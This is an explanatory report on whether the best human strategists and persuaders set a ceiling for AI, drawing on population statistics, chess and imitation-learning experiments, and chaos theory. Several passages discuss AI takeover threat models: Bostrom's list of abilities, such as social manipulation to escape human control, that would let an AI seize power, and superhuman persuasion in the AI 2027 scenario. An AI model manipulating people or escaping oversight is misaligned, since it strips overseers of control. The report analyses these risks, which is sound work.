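# Are the best human leaders a ceiling for AI? The evidence on strategy, management and persuasion

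## What the question asks, and the terms it needs

Strategic capability is skill at choosing long-term courses of action under uncertainty and against opponents, and at getting people to carry them out. Historians attribute unusual strategic capability to statesmen such as Otto von Bismarck, who brought the German states together into one empire in 1871, and business writers attribute it to founders such as Steve Jobs of Apple. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about whether such people are close to the limit of strategic skill. Some think they are, because beyond some point more cleverness brings little further advantage in politics and business. Others think they are only the best of the limited number of people who have lived and had the chance to lead, and that an AI could be much better.

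The blogger Scott Alexander, who worked on a scenario of rapid AI progress called AI 2027, takes the sampling view in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* (2025). His examples of the most persuasive humans include Bill Clinton, Bismarck and Jobs. He argues that such people are some six standard deviations above the average because of the size of the population, not because of a law of nature. The standard deviation, or SD, is the usual unit for how far a person is from a population's average, and on a bell curve about one person in a billion is six SDs above it. Alexander expects fairly modest progress beyond these people, of one, two or three further steps along a line that runs from the most popular child in a group of school friends, through a very good salesman, to Jobs.

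People who think the best human leaders are close to a ceiling for AI usually argue from the nature of the tasks. Few claim that leaders such as Bismarck made no mistakes. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor class AI with electricity and the internet and object to treating it as something like a separate species. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan divides the limits on human ability into computational limits, as in chess, intrinsic limits, as in writing, and limits of knowledge, as in medical research, and argues that most tasks are unlike chess. If so, a machine that calculates faster will far surpass people at chess but gain much less at tasks with intrinsic limits. Narayanan and Kapoor accordingly predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams, at forecasting events such as elections. Boaz Barak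 and Ben Edelman have argued for a related limit, based on how unpredictable the world is. A critic's 2026 reply, *ai is not normal technology*, argues that Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions about forecasting and persuasion are already false or soon will be.

The dispute mixes three questions: whether the best human performance is a ceiling, how far skill could exceed it, and how much the extra skill would achieve. Answering one doesn't settle the others. For example, an AI might plan better than Bismarck but gain little if luck mostly decides the outcome or if its rivals have the same AI.

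### What strategic capability consists of

This report most often uses the division of skills in *Not all capabilities will be created equal*, a February 2025 post on the forum LessWrong. The first part is prediction, meaning an accurate model of some broad domain, especially of individual people and groups. The second is social skill, which includes persuasion, manipulation, delegation and building coalitions. The third is planning and management, which means gathering resources over years and changing the plan as the situation changes. Bismarck needed all three before his war with Austria in 1866. He had to judge whether France would stay out, win Italy as an ally, and keep his own king behind a policy that took years.

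Prediction, persuasion and long-term planning need not improve together, and researchers can't study them in the same way. They can measure a forecaster's skill by checking a few hundred predictions against what happened, and they can measure persuasion in a ten-minute conversation. But a leader makes perhaps a dozen large long-term decisions in a career, each in circumstances that never recur. So the best evidence concerns prediction and persuasion, and it is only weak evidence of whether the same system could run a ministry or a company for a decade.

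### The human record and the ceiling

The human record at a task is the best performance any human has shown. The ceiling is the best performance any possible agent could reach. The two are equal in noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe), because two careful players always draw and no machine can improve on that. They are also equal in a lottery, because every ticket has the same chance of winning and skill makes no difference.

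A military or business leader's results depend on skill, luck, and the army, market or country the leader inherited. A spectacular career is therefore weak evidence of how good human leaders can be until someone separates the leader's contribution from the rest. Economists and management scholars try to do this by estimating the leader effect, the part of the differences in outcomes between organisations or countries that is due to who leads them.

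Katja Grace's *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (AI Impacts, 2022; "x-risk" is short for existential risk) uses the word headroom for the distance between human performance and the ceiling. Grace treats the size of this headroom as an open question that varies from task to task. She expects little of it where people already know what the best performance looks like and can get close to it, as in noughts and crosses, or where better performance quickly becomes intractable, as in weather forecasting. An AI probably can't forecast the weather much further ahead than people can. Every chaotic system has a prediction horizon, a time beyond which forecasts do no better than a simple baseline such as the seasonal average, and more intelligence may extend that horizon only slightly.

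Grace expects much more headroom where human methods are plainly inefficient. People can hold only a few digits in their heads, so one could have guessed before calculators existed that machines would beat them at arithmetic. In chess, theory might give an estimate of the headroom. Chess players have Elo ratings, and when two ratings differ by *d*, the stronger player's expected score is 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)), with a draw counting half. A gap of 200 points gives about 0.76 and a gap of 400 about 0.91. Grace did not know how high perfect play would rate. A reader of Astral Codex Ten objected to talk of unlimited ratings because Elo must level off once there is nothing more to learn about a game.

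Headroom in skill can be large even when the returns to skill, the improvement in the outcome for each further step in skill, are small. Grace supposes that forks are already about 95% as good as they can be, so a designer of genius would add almost nothing. In a contest, however, a slight edge over the opponent may decide the outcome, and it stays valuable as long as the opponent keeps improving. If both sides gain the same edge, neither ends up better off. Grace imagines superb virtual prosecutors facing superb virtual defence attorneys, with much the same verdicts as before. Much of strategy is contest, so the distribution of AI among rivals matters as much as its skill.

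### Better than whom

"Superhuman" means better than the human record at a named task, and the word is misleading if the task isn't named. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, was superhuman only at Go. In strategy, the choice of human opponent also matters, and writers use at least four standards for comparison.

Most people who bring up Bismarck are using the best individual as the standard. That standard is less clear than it seems, because what history credits to one person is largely the work of a group. Bismarck had a foreign ministry and the Prussian general staff, and Jobs had Apple.

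The best group is much harder to surpass than the best individual. Grace points out that the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took a hundred thousand people several years, and that having John von Neumann on the project did not make it quick. A system somewhat better than von Neumann wouldn't have made it quick either. She allows an exception for work that depends on the single best mind. If no human can solve a mathematical problem, human society can't solve it either, so the first AI to solve it surpasses both the best individual and society. Strategy seems to involve both kinds of work, since finding a plan that nobody else saw resembles solving the mathematical problem, and carrying it out resembles the Manhattan Project.

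*From AGI to ASI*, by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), uses "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) for a system at roughly the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks, and "artificial superintelligence" (ASI) for one that exceeds large collectives of human experts on virtually all tasks and domains of human activity. The standard for a collective is the best that a large, well-coordinated group recruited from the whole of humanity could achieve, whether through its best member or through a team of the ideal size. The paper's example is tens of thousands of experts working on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. An ASI would reliably beat them, and do it perhaps ten times faster. In the broad sense, "superintelligence" also covers the weaker case of a system that outperforms the best individuals at nearly all cognitive tasks.

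The third kind of opponent, and the relevant one for Grace, is a human with AI tools. An AI agent (an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a goal by itself) that made pictures would have been far faster than an artist in 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than an artist with an image generator in late 2022. She thinks agents keep their advantage in brief, fast work, where using a tool takes time, and lose most of it in large single decisions. Someone who can multiply in their head shops a little better than other people but makes large financial choices no better, because anyone will use a calculator for those. She lists rapid interaction with people and rapidly changing strategic situations among the areas where agents might keep a substantial lead, so her argument that tools narrow the gap is weaker for human strategists than for human scientists.

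Experiments differ in the opponents they choose. In *Import AI 462*, Clark describes a 2026 persuasion study that compared AI systems with random members of the public, elite debaters, debaters who had trained with a coaching tool built around the AI, and professional fundraisers. Coaching improved the debaters, but they still lost until the researchers limited the AI to human typing speed and message length. Whether that result shows better persuasion or only faster typing depends on which opponent and rules one considers fair.

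The last standard is perfect play, the only one that is the same as the ceiling. In noughts and crosses, anyone can write out perfect play. For general intelligence, the theoretical counterpart is AIXI, an idealised agent that considers every computable hypothesis about its surroundings, gives simpler ones more weight, updates on what it observes and plans accordingly. Genewein and colleagues treat AIXI as the end point of machine intelligence because no other agent earns a higher expected reward, averaged over all computable tasks with simpler ones counting more. But AIXI is incomputable, so nobody can run it or use it to calculate how well anyone could have handled the diplomacy of 1866. Being best on average also does not make it best in each case. The same researchers list limits that would apply to any superintelligence. Economies and societies unfold in real time, and imprecise measurement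 restricts what anyone can predict or control. The researchers concede that such limits rarely settle whether a specific feat is possible.

### Bostrom's forms of superintelligence

Much of the vocabulary of this debate comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). The encyclopedia article *Nick Bostrom* gives his definition of superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. The reading-group notes *Superintelligence 5* summarise the three forms he distinguishes. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects and does best on work that splits into parts. A quality superintelligence can carry out intellectual tasks that humans in practice cannot, much as humans can do things that other animals can't.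 Bostrom thinks each form could eventually build the others, so all three could eventually achieve the same things, though they differ in what they can do directly.

The distinction matters for strategy because a system can surpass the human record through speed or numbers, without having any idea that a human could not have had. A Bismarck who could think for a month between two dispatches, or post a copy of himself to every embassy in Europe, would outdo the historical Bismarck even if nobody could improve on his judgements. Only a quality superintelligence depends on there being better judgements to find. Speed and numbers also have limits. Thinking faster does not make outside events such as elections happen sooner, and adding people does not always help much. According to the notes on Bostrom's chapter, a person running at ten times normal speed finds a fact on the internet ten times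 sooner, while ten people searching side by side find it only a little sooner than one.

Bostrom also lists six abilities that would help an AI take control of the world: intelligence amplification, strategizing, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. A companion set of notes, *Superintelligence 8*, reproduces the list. Strategizing would help the AI achieve distant goals and overcome opposition. Social manipulation would help it win support, encourage the courses of action it wants, and escape human control. Together, these two abilities roughly cover strategic capability. But Bostrom counts such an ability as a "superpower" only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation. An AI could be a better strategist than any human who ever lived and still fall far short of that.

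### "Strategically superhuman" agents

The February 2025 post that supplied the three-part division argues that terms like AGI and superintelligence fail to pick out the abilities that would bring humanity to a point of no return. It suggests watching for "strategically superhuman AI agents", which are better than the best groups of humans at strategic action in the real world. Such agents wouldn't need much of what AGI definitions require, since an AI that can't handle a Rubik's Cube can pay or persuade somebody who can. The writer also claims that existential risk from AI will arrive no sooner than agents with human-level strategic ability, and probably soon after them. From then on, the writer argues, either the agents' goals must be compatible with human interests or people must model and enforce limits on what the agents can do. The writer is particularly worried about attempts to build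 AI chief executives, generals and presidents, because those jobs demand strategic ability most directly.

A commenter replied that this standard changes over time. If people use strong AI systems themselves, the best human groups improve, and AI might never cross the threshold however powerful it became. The writer agreed, since human strategic capacity changes anyway (crowdfunding made new kinds of coordination possible), and granted that people could in principle stay ahead of AI this way. It was not the writer's main hope, because AI systems could adopt most of the same improvements, though brain–computer interfaces would be an exception. Genewein and colleagues met the same difficulty and fixed the human side at 2010 technology, so that nobody can pass the test by building a superintelligence and asking it for the answer. A fixed date makes measurement cleaner, but a standard that changes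 with technology seems better for predicting who would win an actual contest, since real opponents will use whatever tools they have.

Another commenter asked about a small agent with hardly any money, running on a laptop. The writer replied that it does not qualify, because the definition concerns action in a situation and so includes the resources to act. That makes sense for a warning threshold, but it counts money and position as part of ability. Strategic capability, as defined at the outset, is skill alone, so a chess master who starts a game without a queen is still a master, even though they may well lose.

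Estimates of catastrophic risk depend on all this through one premise, which the argument map *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"* states as the claim that an early superintelligence would be clever enough, and physically able, to take control of everything on earth that it could use, people included. That premise would be weaker if there were little headroom in strategy or if returns to skill were low. In a review quoted in the notes on Bostrom's list of abilities, the computer scientist Ernest Davis doubts that a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power, and asks what follows if a supercomputer is to us as an elephant is to a mouse. Grace thinks that a small gap between AI agents and people with good tools would make any loss of control slower and easier to prevent, though she guesses there is a lot of headroom. Astral Codex Ten treats superhuman persuasion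 as speeding up the AI 2027 scenario but not as necessary to it. The evidence on strategy therefore matters a great deal to someone who expects AI to gain control by outmanoeuvring people, and much less to someone who expects it to use hacking or new weapons.

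## Why the best human on record need not be the limit

The argument that leaders such as Bismarck can be surpassed starts with the bell curve of human ability. In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander treats charisma as an ordinary skill that some people have more of, probably because they learn more from each social interaction. Bill Clinton is at the far end of the curve for charisma, as the sprinter Usain Bolt is for running.

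The top human running speed could be set by the number of people or by a hard limit. If the number of people sets it, Bolt is the one runner among billions who is six SDs above the average. If a law of nature stopped everything from moving faster than 15 miles per hour, many athletic people would run at very nearly that speed, and none of them would stand out. Bolt does stand out, so population size seems to explain his position better. The number of people has nothing to do with the laws of physics, so Alexander says it would take a "crazy coincidence" for the best human to be right at the physical limit as well. That limit is the speed of light, which he puts at about ten million times Bolt's best. He sees no reason to expect anything different for charisma.

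### The best of a given number of people

The effect of population size is easy to calculate if the skill follows a normal distribution, the standard mathematical form of the bell curve. Write Φ(x) for the share of people who are less than x SDs above the average. If N people get their skill independently, the probability that all of them fall below x is Φ(x)^N. The best of them will typically be near the x at which 1 − Φ(x) = 1/N, since on average one person in a group of that size is above that point. (The chance that at least one person is above it is about 63%.)

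| Number of people | Typical position of the best one |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.1 SD above the average |
| 1 million | 4.8 SD |
| 1 billion | 6.0 SD |
| 100 billion (roughly everyone ever born) | 6.7 SD |

The record rises more and more slowly as the population grows. The best of the eight billion people alive today would be about 6.3 SDs above the mean, and including everyone who has died raises that by only about 0.4. Finding someone a full SD above the best of a hundred billion would take about 150 trillion people. Human records can therefore look like a limit even where none exists. But engineers don't have to wait for the right person to be born. They exceeded the speed of the fastest runners by building vehicles.

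Only a small fraction of those hundred billion people ever had the chance to lead anything. If a million of them did, and birth and luck alone decided which ones, the best of them would be about 4.8 SDs above the mean, roughly two SDs short of the best person who ever lived. Skill surely helped some of them get there, so the real gap is probably smaller. Still, the human record in strategy may be some way below what humans could have done. This is less likely for sprinting, since nearly every child has raced somebody.

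### Testing the argument

Noughts and crosses, where people do reach the ceiling, fits Alexander's reasoning well, since hundreds of millions of adults are tied for first place.

But bunching reveals only ceilings that many people can reach. With eight billion people, a ceiling at four SDs would leave about 250,000 of them tied at the top, and a ceiling at five SDs about 2,300. A ceiling at six SDs would leave eight, who would look like an ordinary group of champions, and nobody would notice a ceiling at seven. So the absence of bunching is good evidence against a low ceiling, but the case against a ceiling just above the record rests only on how surprising it would be for a ceiling to happen to fall there. That depends on where one thought ceilings might be before seeing the evidence. Someone who thought a ceiling equally likely anywhere from zero to ten SDs, and then ruled out everything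 below six, would give a 25% chance to a ceiling between six and seven. Someone who started with an equal chance anywhere up to a thousand SDs would give it about 0.1%.

The usual explanation of bell curves supports the wider range. A trait comes out roughly normal when many small, separate influences add up. Suppose 1,000 equally important factors, genetic or otherwise, each go well or badly with even odds. On average 500 go well, with an SD of about 16, and the best of a hundred billion people would have about 606 go well. A person for whom all 1,000 went well would be more than 31 SDs above the average. Real influences interact, and some conflict, so the simple sum presumably breaks down long before that, but it illustrates how far the best person in even a very large population can fall short of what is possible.

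Muscles and tendons limit how fast a person can run, and Usain Bolt may be fairly close to that limit. A car can go faster because it doesn't rely on them. Whether an AI can escape the limits on human strategists similarly depends on where those limits come from. If they come from human brains, with their small working memory and need for sleep, an AI needn't share them. If they come from the task, because listeners will change their minds only so far or nobody can see far ahead, an AI will face them too.

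Luck is a bigger problem for applying the argument to leaders. If a billion people each toss a coin until it lands tails, the luckiest will probably get about thirty heads in a row, even though nobody has any skill at tossing coins. Bolt's races were timed, and he won repeatedly. Most famous politicians rose to power only once or twice, which makes it hard to tell extraordinary talent from ordinary talent at the right time and place. Leaders' careers could differ enormously even if they all had nearly the same skill, close to the ceiling.

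Standard deviations also mean less for charisma than for speed, because speed has its own unit. If adults sprinted at an average of 6 metres per second with an SD of 1 (round numbers for illustration), a car at 50 metres per second would be 44 SDs above the average, which makes sense even though no population would ever contain such a runner. IQ has no comparable unit. Test makers rank a sample of people and assign scores so that the results form a normal curve with a mean of 100 and an SD of 15, so the bell shape comes from the scoring. This procedure could hide a ceiling. If the 250,000 fastest people all ran between 14.9 and 15 miles per hour, a scorer who knew only their ranks would spread them out from four SDs to more than six. Charisma and strategic skill have no unit either, so putting Clinton at six SDs only ranks him at about one in a billion and doesn't measure how much more persuasive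 a better persuader would be.

The argument therefore suggests that there is probably some room above the best human on record, more so in skills that depend on brains than in those that depend on circumstances, but it doesn't establish how much. Alexander worries that people will think he means a god-like power to hypnotise anyone and then dismiss the idea. The curve also doesn't show how useful extra skill would be. For example, a sprinter 1% faster than Bolt would win Olympic titles but wouldn't deliver letters noticeably sooner.

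### Humans as the first species to build a civilisation

Another argument, made by Bostrom among others, is that if a species builds a civilisation as soon as it is able to, humans are close to the minimum intelligence required, and it would be odd if that were also the maximum. Human brains have probably changed little in the past 20,000 years, and in that time, which is almost immediate on an evolutionary timescale, people went from hunting and gathering to cities and computers. Earlier, somewhat less capable hominids lived for millions of years without doing anything similar. Similarly, the first animals with primitive lungs could live on land because they had few competitors there, and their descendants became far better at it.

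Humans may, however, have been well above the minimum intelligence needed for civilization long before they built one. Anatomically modern humans have existed for about 300,000 years, and for most of that time they built no cities. Farming then began in several separate regions within a few thousand years of the end of the last ice age, which suggests that climate, population or accumulated know-how had been holding people back.

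Natural selection plausibly increased human intelligence until more of it brought no net benefit, as people who expect little headroom often argue, but it did so in an animal that had to find food for its brain and get its head through a birth canal. The human brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy. A forager could also benefit from a clever companion's ideas without needing a bigger brain. None of this constrains a data centre. Natural selection does sometimes reach a physical limit, as in the rod cells of the human eye, which respond to single photons. But almost everyone has such cells, which is the bunching that Alexander would predict.

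Speed alone could also make an AI a better strategist than any person, because generals and negotiators have to decide by a certain day. A mind that reached an answer in an hour would beat one that needed a century to reach the same answer. This would be true even if, as some people suspect, there is no higher kind of intelligence to reach because a person with enough time, paper and computers could learn anything that any mind could.

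Evolution probably left more room for improvement in planning and calculation than in face-to-face persuasion. Our ancestors had to win allies and resist manipulation, but they never had to keep track of forty thousand shipments.

### Predicting an author and imitating one

Room to improve on the best human record would matter less if AI systems could only copy people. A large language model, the kind of system behind today's chatbots, first learns to predict text that people wrote. It assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and training adjusts it to give more probability to the token that actually came next. *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?*, an online post about hypothetical future models, argues that this training does not limit a model to the abilities of the smartest author whose text it learns from.

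The usual argument that AI trained on human text could surpass the people who wrote it is that predicting a text can be much harder than writing it. *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, imagines a list in which each line gives the product of two prime numbers, followed by the primes. Whoever wrote the list only had to multiply, but a system predicting each line from left to right has to factorise the product, which no practical method can do for large primes. Similarly, a scientist writes down what an experiment found, but a system predicting the report has to work out the result before reading it. Yudkowsky adds that people make mistakes without trying, while predicting a particular person's mistakes takes a detailed understanding of that person.

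*The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated*, a 2026 newsletter post, borrows a medical example from Yudkowsky and Soares. Doctors who don't understand a new disease write in their notes that a bat farmer came in with a cough and later had a fever. A model that keeps improving at predicting such notes will eventually need something like a theory of the disease, which the doctors never had.

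Like these case notes, records of strategy such as diplomatic dispatches, company reports and war coverage show what happened next, whether or not the writer saw it coming. A model that could predict these records well would understand negotiations and wars better than the people who wrote about them. But there are far fewer wars and mergers than patients, and leaders wrote many of the accounts themselves, years later. None of the records can show what would have happened if the leaders had decided differently.

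Commenters on Yudkowsky's post agreed with him that training keeps rewarding improvement after a model reaches human level. An actual model may still not get beyond that level, because a system of limited size may stop well short of perfect prediction. One commenter also objected to Yudkowsky's statement that the models' task is "harder than being an actual human", arguing that being human has no maximum score either and that more intelligent people do better at it.

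A model's output also doesn't show everything it has learned. In Yudkowsky's comparison, an actress who understood someone perfectly would reproduce that person's errors when playing them, however clever she was. Likewise, a language model with only this training would tend to continue a war plan as a typical human planner would, and its developers would need other methods to get a better plan from it.

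Prediction may still be a good way to acquire abilities. Alexander's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* compares it with predictive coding, the theory that the brain learns by constantly predicting what it will sense next. If the theory is right, people's ability to plan also came from training on a prediction task with no obvious connection to planning.

### Learning from many people at once

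In the simplest setting, a model that imitates experts exactly cannot beat the best of them. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, suppose that k experts answer the same kinds of question equally often, and that expert i gives answer y to question x with probability f_i(y|x). A model that fits the data perfectly learns the average, (1/k) Σ f_i(y|x), so its expected score is the average of the experts' expected scores, which can't be higher than the best expert's.

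The result changes if the model always gives its most probable answer. Developers control this with a setting called temperature. At temperature 1 the model picks answers in proportion to their probabilities, and near 0 it almost always picks the most likely one. Picking the most likely answer amounts to a majority vote among the experts, which removes many of their errors as long as they make different ones. For example, if a hundred advisers are each right 60% of the time on a yes-or-no question, and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 97% of the time.

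Zhang and colleagues tested whether a model can play chess better than the people it learned from. They trained three models on games from the website Lichess, using players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500 respectively. The models saw the moves and results as text, without a board or the rules. The researchers rated each model over 300 games against the chess program Stockfish at three strengths, and counted a loss whenever the model failed to produce a legal move in five attempts. At a temperature of 0.001, the model trained on players up to 1000 reached about 1450, and the one trained on players up to 1300 reached about 1500. By the Elo formula, the first model's 450-point lead over the best players it learned from means an expected score of about 0.93 against them. Most of the improvement came from a small number of positions, probably those in which individual players blunder.

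The model that learned from players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. The researchers hypothesize that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but that a 1500-rated player does not resemble a 2000-rated player who makes random mistakes. They also found that the stronger players' moves varied less. They see no evidence in the experiment that a model can find solutions a human expert couldn't devise. This matters for strategy because the question there is about the best leaders, not average ones. Voting might raise a model from the level of ordinary managers to that of a very good one, but it wouldn't correct an error that a whole profession shares. Many European generals before 1914 had too much faith in the attack, and a majority vote among them would have preserved that error.

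Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, went on to study experts who know different things. They made up a large set of facts about fictional people and places, gave each simulated expert knowledge of some of them, and trained small language models on paragraphs generated from what each expert believed. With 100 experts who each knew 20% of the facts and erred at random on the rest, a model answered over 80% of questions correctly. In another experiment, the experts specialised and each knew only 1% or 10% of the facts. With enough experts, the models were nearly perfect, as long as the experts wrote mostly about what they knew. For two experts a and b, this means the average of (r_a − r_b)(g_a − g_b) must be above zero, where r is how well each would answer a question and g is how likely each is to be the one who writes about it.

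I doubt that writing about strategy meets this condition very well. 

People who have won a campaign or a takeover often keep their methods private, while commentators who have never run one write constantly.

The hardest questions in the study required two facts, and no single expert knew both. One expert might know who composed a song, and another where that composer was born. A model answered 34% of these questions correctly, compared with 20% for a simple shortcut. When it wrote out the intermediate step, it answered over 60% correctly. Abreu and colleagues note that their framework does not cover the discovery of new skills.

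A system could still pass the human record in strategy by combining skills that people already have. Alexander suggests that a superintelligence could at the very least combine the talents of Clinton, Bismarck, Jobs, the political adviser Dominic Cummings and the singer Taylor Swift. If five such talents were independent and each occurred in one person in a thousand, only one person in 10^15 would have all five, and 10^15 is about ten thousand times the number of people ever born. Real talents correlate, so such people are less rare, but a model that learned from all five kinds of people wouldn't need any one person to have every talent.

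### Learning from results

A system that learns from results doesn't need a teacher who is better than it is. In reinforcement learning, the system tries actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn a reward. Programs that learned chess and Go by playing against themselves became better than any human. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025), a survey of methods for learning from experts, notes that people are often confused about how an agent that only mimics an expert could outperform that expert. *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds reinforcement learning to imitation in order to surpass experts, because real experts are fallible and imitation tends to reproduce their patterns of behaviour.

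*Going Beyond Expert Performance* warns that exhaustive exploration can take millions of interactions before a system performs satisfactorily. That many attempts are possible in Go but not in war. *Beyond-Expert Performance with Limited Demonstrations* (2025) reduces the number of attempts needed by starting from a few expert examples and rewarding the system for exploring where it is uncertain. The method outperformed earlier ones, but it assumes that seeking novelty goes together with doing the task well. That is reasonable for a video game in which reaching new places means progress, but in diplomacy, novelty for its own sake seems at least as likely to cause a crisis as to help.

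Developers now train language models in several of these ways. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post remarked that the limits of a model trained only to predict human text had become an academic question by 2024, because developers were also using synthetic data and feedback from human raters. Human feedback can reintroduce a human limit, though, because raters can only reward a plan if they recognise that it is good. Proofs that a computer can check avoid this problem, but most strategic plans can't be checked that way, and their results may take years to arrive. Reinforcement learning will therefore probably surpass the human examples soonest in the parts of strategy where results are quick and clear, such as whether a listener changed their mind or whether a forecast for next month came true.

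## The argument that an unpredictable world limits what strategy can gain

People who run countries and companies rarely get the quick, clear results that make learning easy. In *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* (2022), Barak and Edelman accept that AI will eventually process information far better than any human. They expect this advantage to matter a great deal in engineering but much less in long-term strategy, because beyond some point no amount of intelligence lets anyone foresee a decision's consequences.

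They call a goal short-term if people can judge the result on its own merits. Examples are designing software, designing a bridge and choosing shares to hold for a week. Engineers can test whether a bridge design will bear its load before anyone builds it. Maximising a company's market value over the next decade is a long-term goal, because nobody can judge a plan for it with confidence until the company has carried it out.

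An elaborate model easily beats a simple rule of thumb at short range, but does no better beyond the prediction horizon. Barak and Edelman conclude that extra information processing helps less the further ahead a decision-maker has to predict. This most affects plans that depend on many predictions in a row. If each of ten steps independently has an 80% chance of going as predicted, the chance that all ten do is about 11%. A chess program can rely on a long plan, such as one that sacrifices its queen, because it has worked out an answer to every likely reply and nothing outside the board can interfere.

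### A human leader with AI advisers

Barak and Edelman say that an AI leader's real rival is a human leader with AI engineers and advisers. They imagine two firms, one with a human chief executive and AI staff, the other with AI in both roles. Both have excellent software, designs and market analysis, so the all-AI firm is ahead only if its chief executive adds something that the human with AI staff cannot.

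An AI adviser could simulate the effects of a decision and justify its recommendation by a measure that people understand. For example, it could recommend selling a product at a loss to gain market share. An AI chief executive would add something only if its best strategy had no short justification, like a chess move that can be justified only by a huge tree of possible continuations. The board would have to follow such a strategy blindly for years. Barak and Edelman see little or no evidence that strategies like this work outside games. A human can check a plan that has a short justification, and checking is usually easier than discovering. Undergraduates now learn quantum mechanics, which took generations of scientists to discover.

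They note that Swedish chief executives and politicians scored lower than doctors on army entrance tests, and that Steve Jobs had much more success at Apple than at NeXT, his other computer company. They are also sceptical about superhuman manipulation, which they compare to talking a dog into giving up a bone.

One detail in Barak and Edelman's own essay weakens their comparison between the two firms. In the 1990s and 2000s, teams of a human and a chess program consistently beat programs playing alone. No major tournament for such teams seems to have taken place since programs became much stronger, presumably because the human would add nothing. Business is much less predictable than chess, but if a human chief executive also came to add nothing, the human would run the first firm in name only. A reader of the essay also objected that an AI needs only one area in which deep plans give it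 an advantage, so Barak and Edelman would have to rule out every such area.

AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) partly defends Barak and Edelman's argument. Even in an unpredictable field, it takes skill to work out which rules of thumb are best. Unpredictability therefore doesn't necessarily reduce the skill needed for the best possible performance, but it does reduce the benefit of each further step in intelligence. On this view, Barak and Edelman have shown that a superintelligence's advantage may be smaller than people expect, but not that it is close to zero, and humans with narrow AI tools probably couldn't compete with a superintelligence. This seems a fair assessment.

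### Why better data adds so little time

The mathematical support for a prediction horizon comes from chaos theory. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) argues that no measurement is exact and that uncertainty grows exponentially with time in a chaotic system, so approximate knowledge of the present gives approximate knowledge of the future only for a while. This is a reply to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who in 1814 imagined an intellect that knew the position of everything in the universe and could therefore calculate the whole future.

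Suppose errors in a weather forecast double every 1.5 days, a round figure for illustration. If the forecast starts with an error of *e* and becomes useless once the error reaches *E*, it lasts for 1.5 × log₂(*E*/*e*) days. Data a thousand times more accurate divides *e* by 1,000. Since 1,000 is about 2¹⁰, the error needs ten more doublings, so the forecast lasts only about 15 days longer.

The gain depends on how quickly errors double. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) gives a doubling time of about one day for two AI weather models and cites a 1966 study that found five days in an early computer model of the atmosphere.

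| Errors double every | Data 10 times better adds | Data 1,000 times better adds | Data a million times better adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 3 days | 10 days | 20 days |
| 1.5 days | 5 days | 15 days | 30 days |
| 5 days | 17 days | 50 days | 100 days |

These calculations assume that errors of every size double at the same rate. Many meteorologists believe that very small disturbances grow faster than large ones. If so, each improvement in the data extends the forecast by less than the last, and the total gain has an upper limit however good the data.

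Heninger (2023) analyses an even simpler case, an idealised pinball machine with three round disks of radius 2 cm, 5 cm apart. When the ball bounces off a curved surface, a small uncertainty about its path becomes an uncertainty about its angle, which widens as the ball travels to the next disk. Each bounce multiplies the uncertainty by at least 2 × 5/2 = 5. After 12 bounces, an uncertainty the size of an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ metres, grows to at least 2.4 cm. That is more than the radius of a disk, so nobody can predict whether the ball will hit the next one. If the ball's position were known only to a tenth of a millimetre, prediction would fail after four bounces, so measuring a million times more precisely adds only eight or nine. Better reasoning doesn't help, because calculating the ball's path takes only school geometry.

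Nobody knows how quickly forecast errors double in diplomacy, and Barak and Edelman don't claim that societies meet the formal definition of a chaotic system. For politics, the case rests on examples. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016) quotes one from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who ask what the twentieth century would have been like if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. It would surely have been very different, and nobody in 1875 could have known how it would turn out. Markets are hard to predict because traders who find patterns remove them by trading on them.

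But some human behaviour is predictable long in advance, as AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) notes. Military planners can estimate quite well how many twenty-year-olds a neighbouring country will have in fifteen years, because those people are already five years old.

### Whether the weather limit has moved

Meteorologists have long put the limit of detailed weather forecasting at about two weeks. Vonich and Hakim challenged this limit with GraphCast, an AI model that predicts the weather six hours ahead, then uses that prediction to make the next one. For 732 starting times in 2020, they ran the model forward from the recorded weather and compared its forecasts with what happened. They then traced the error back through the model to find which small changes in the starting data would reduce it, made those changes, and repeated the process over longer and longer periods.

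Adjusting the starting data reduced the average error at ten days by 86%. In a set of 61 forecasts adjusted over 32 days, some skill remained for about 33 days, and the forecasts met the usual standard of usefulness for 27.5 days. On the strict view of chaos, no starting data should have produced forecasts that stayed skillful for so long.

But the method works only when the forecaster already knows the weather that followed. Vonich and Hakim say finding such starting data in real time remains an open problem. Historians can similarly find a set of assumptions from which the First World War seems to follow. Even if those assumptions are correct, nobody in 1913 could have selected them by checking them against the events of 1914.

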